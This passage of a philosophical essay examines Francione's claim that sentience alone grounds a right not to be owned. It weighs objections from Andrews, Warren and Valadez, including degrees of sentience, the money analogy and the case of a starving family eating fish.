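Most people who care about animals accept the first three, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Andrews (2018), in *Chicken minds and moral standing*, agrees with Francione on much. She thinks a chicken's moral standing depends on its caring about what happens to it and has nothing to do with its sense of number. But she concludes that people must not interfere with a sentient creature's desires without "some good reason". That leaves room to argue about which reasons are good enough, and Francione's right is meant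 to end that argument.

An article from the Prindle Institute considers another way to limit what animals are owed, based on the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's view that animals have rights of differing content and strength. A migratory bird needs thousands of miles to live as it wants, while another animal may never leave a single acre, so the second animal's right to freedom of movement requires less. Similarly, a fish might have a weaker right to life than a person. Someone who holds this view doesn't deny that fish are sentient or add another test for moral status, but does deny that having moral status rules out being eaten.

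Francione replies that ownership would soon reduce such a weak right to nothing. That may be true, but it is a claim about law and human behaviour, which better evidence of sentience wouldn't establish. His inference from sentience to the right depends on both this claim and his argument that other mental abilities are irrelevant to ownership.

### Valadez on degrees of sentience

Sentience may also vary too much between animals to support equal status. In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, the philosopher Jorge Valadez mainly criticises Alasdair Cochrane, who holds that all sentient animals have equal moral worth, but he extends the criticism to others who base equality on sentience. A frog and a chimpanzee can both feel pain, but the chimpanzee can also suffer for life from early abuse or the loss of its companions, which a frog probably can't. Some animals also seem to know when they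 are unsure. A dolphin called Natua had to tell high sounds from low ones, and he pressed a button to skip the question when the difference became too small.

Cochrane rejected moral agency as the basis of moral status partly because people have it to different degrees. Valadez answers that sentience comes in degrees too. Cochrane could reply that a being either has interests or doesn't, so all beings with interests are equal. Valadez, following Federico Zuolo, compares this with money, which a person either has or doesn't have, though it doesn't follow that everyone with money is equally rich.

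The comparison is good, and Francione can use it too. A person with ten pounds has as much right not to be robbed as a millionaire, even though the millionaire has more to lose. Similarly, a frog and a chimpanzee could have an equal right not to be owned, even though the chimpanzee can suffer in more ways.

Valadez proposes four levels of status, from highest to lowest: humans, "animal persons" such as great apes and dolphins, "animal selves" such as dogs and pigs, and simpler creatures such as toads, crabs and sardines. He bases the levels on how many kinds of harm an animal can suffer and how much care it needs, rather than on how valuable it is. They are meant to guide the use of scarce money and labour, for instance in medical research. That is mostly a question about whom to help, and a rule against owning frogs doesn't oblige anyone to provide them with medical care.

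Valadez thinks his levels also protect people with severe cognitive disabilities, who need a great deal of care. But he excludes vulnerability that comes from circumstances, such as cancer, because the levels are supposed to reflect what a being is inherently like. It isn't clear why a brain injury should raise a person's status if an illness doesn't.

Valadez's hardest case for Francione is a family with young children, lost in the wilderness, who will starve unless they catch some fish. Nearly everyone would let them, and Valadez asks how this can be right if the fish has equal worth. The fish isn't attacking anyone, and eating it is a very clear case of using somebody as a resource. Francione could say that the parents do wrong but shouldn't be blamed. Most people would judge them very differently, though, if they killed and ate a stranger. In the burning house case, Francione breaks the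 tie by saying that we know better what death means to another human. This helps to decide whom to rescue, but it doesn't explain why the parents may eat the fish and not the stranger if both have the same right not to be used.
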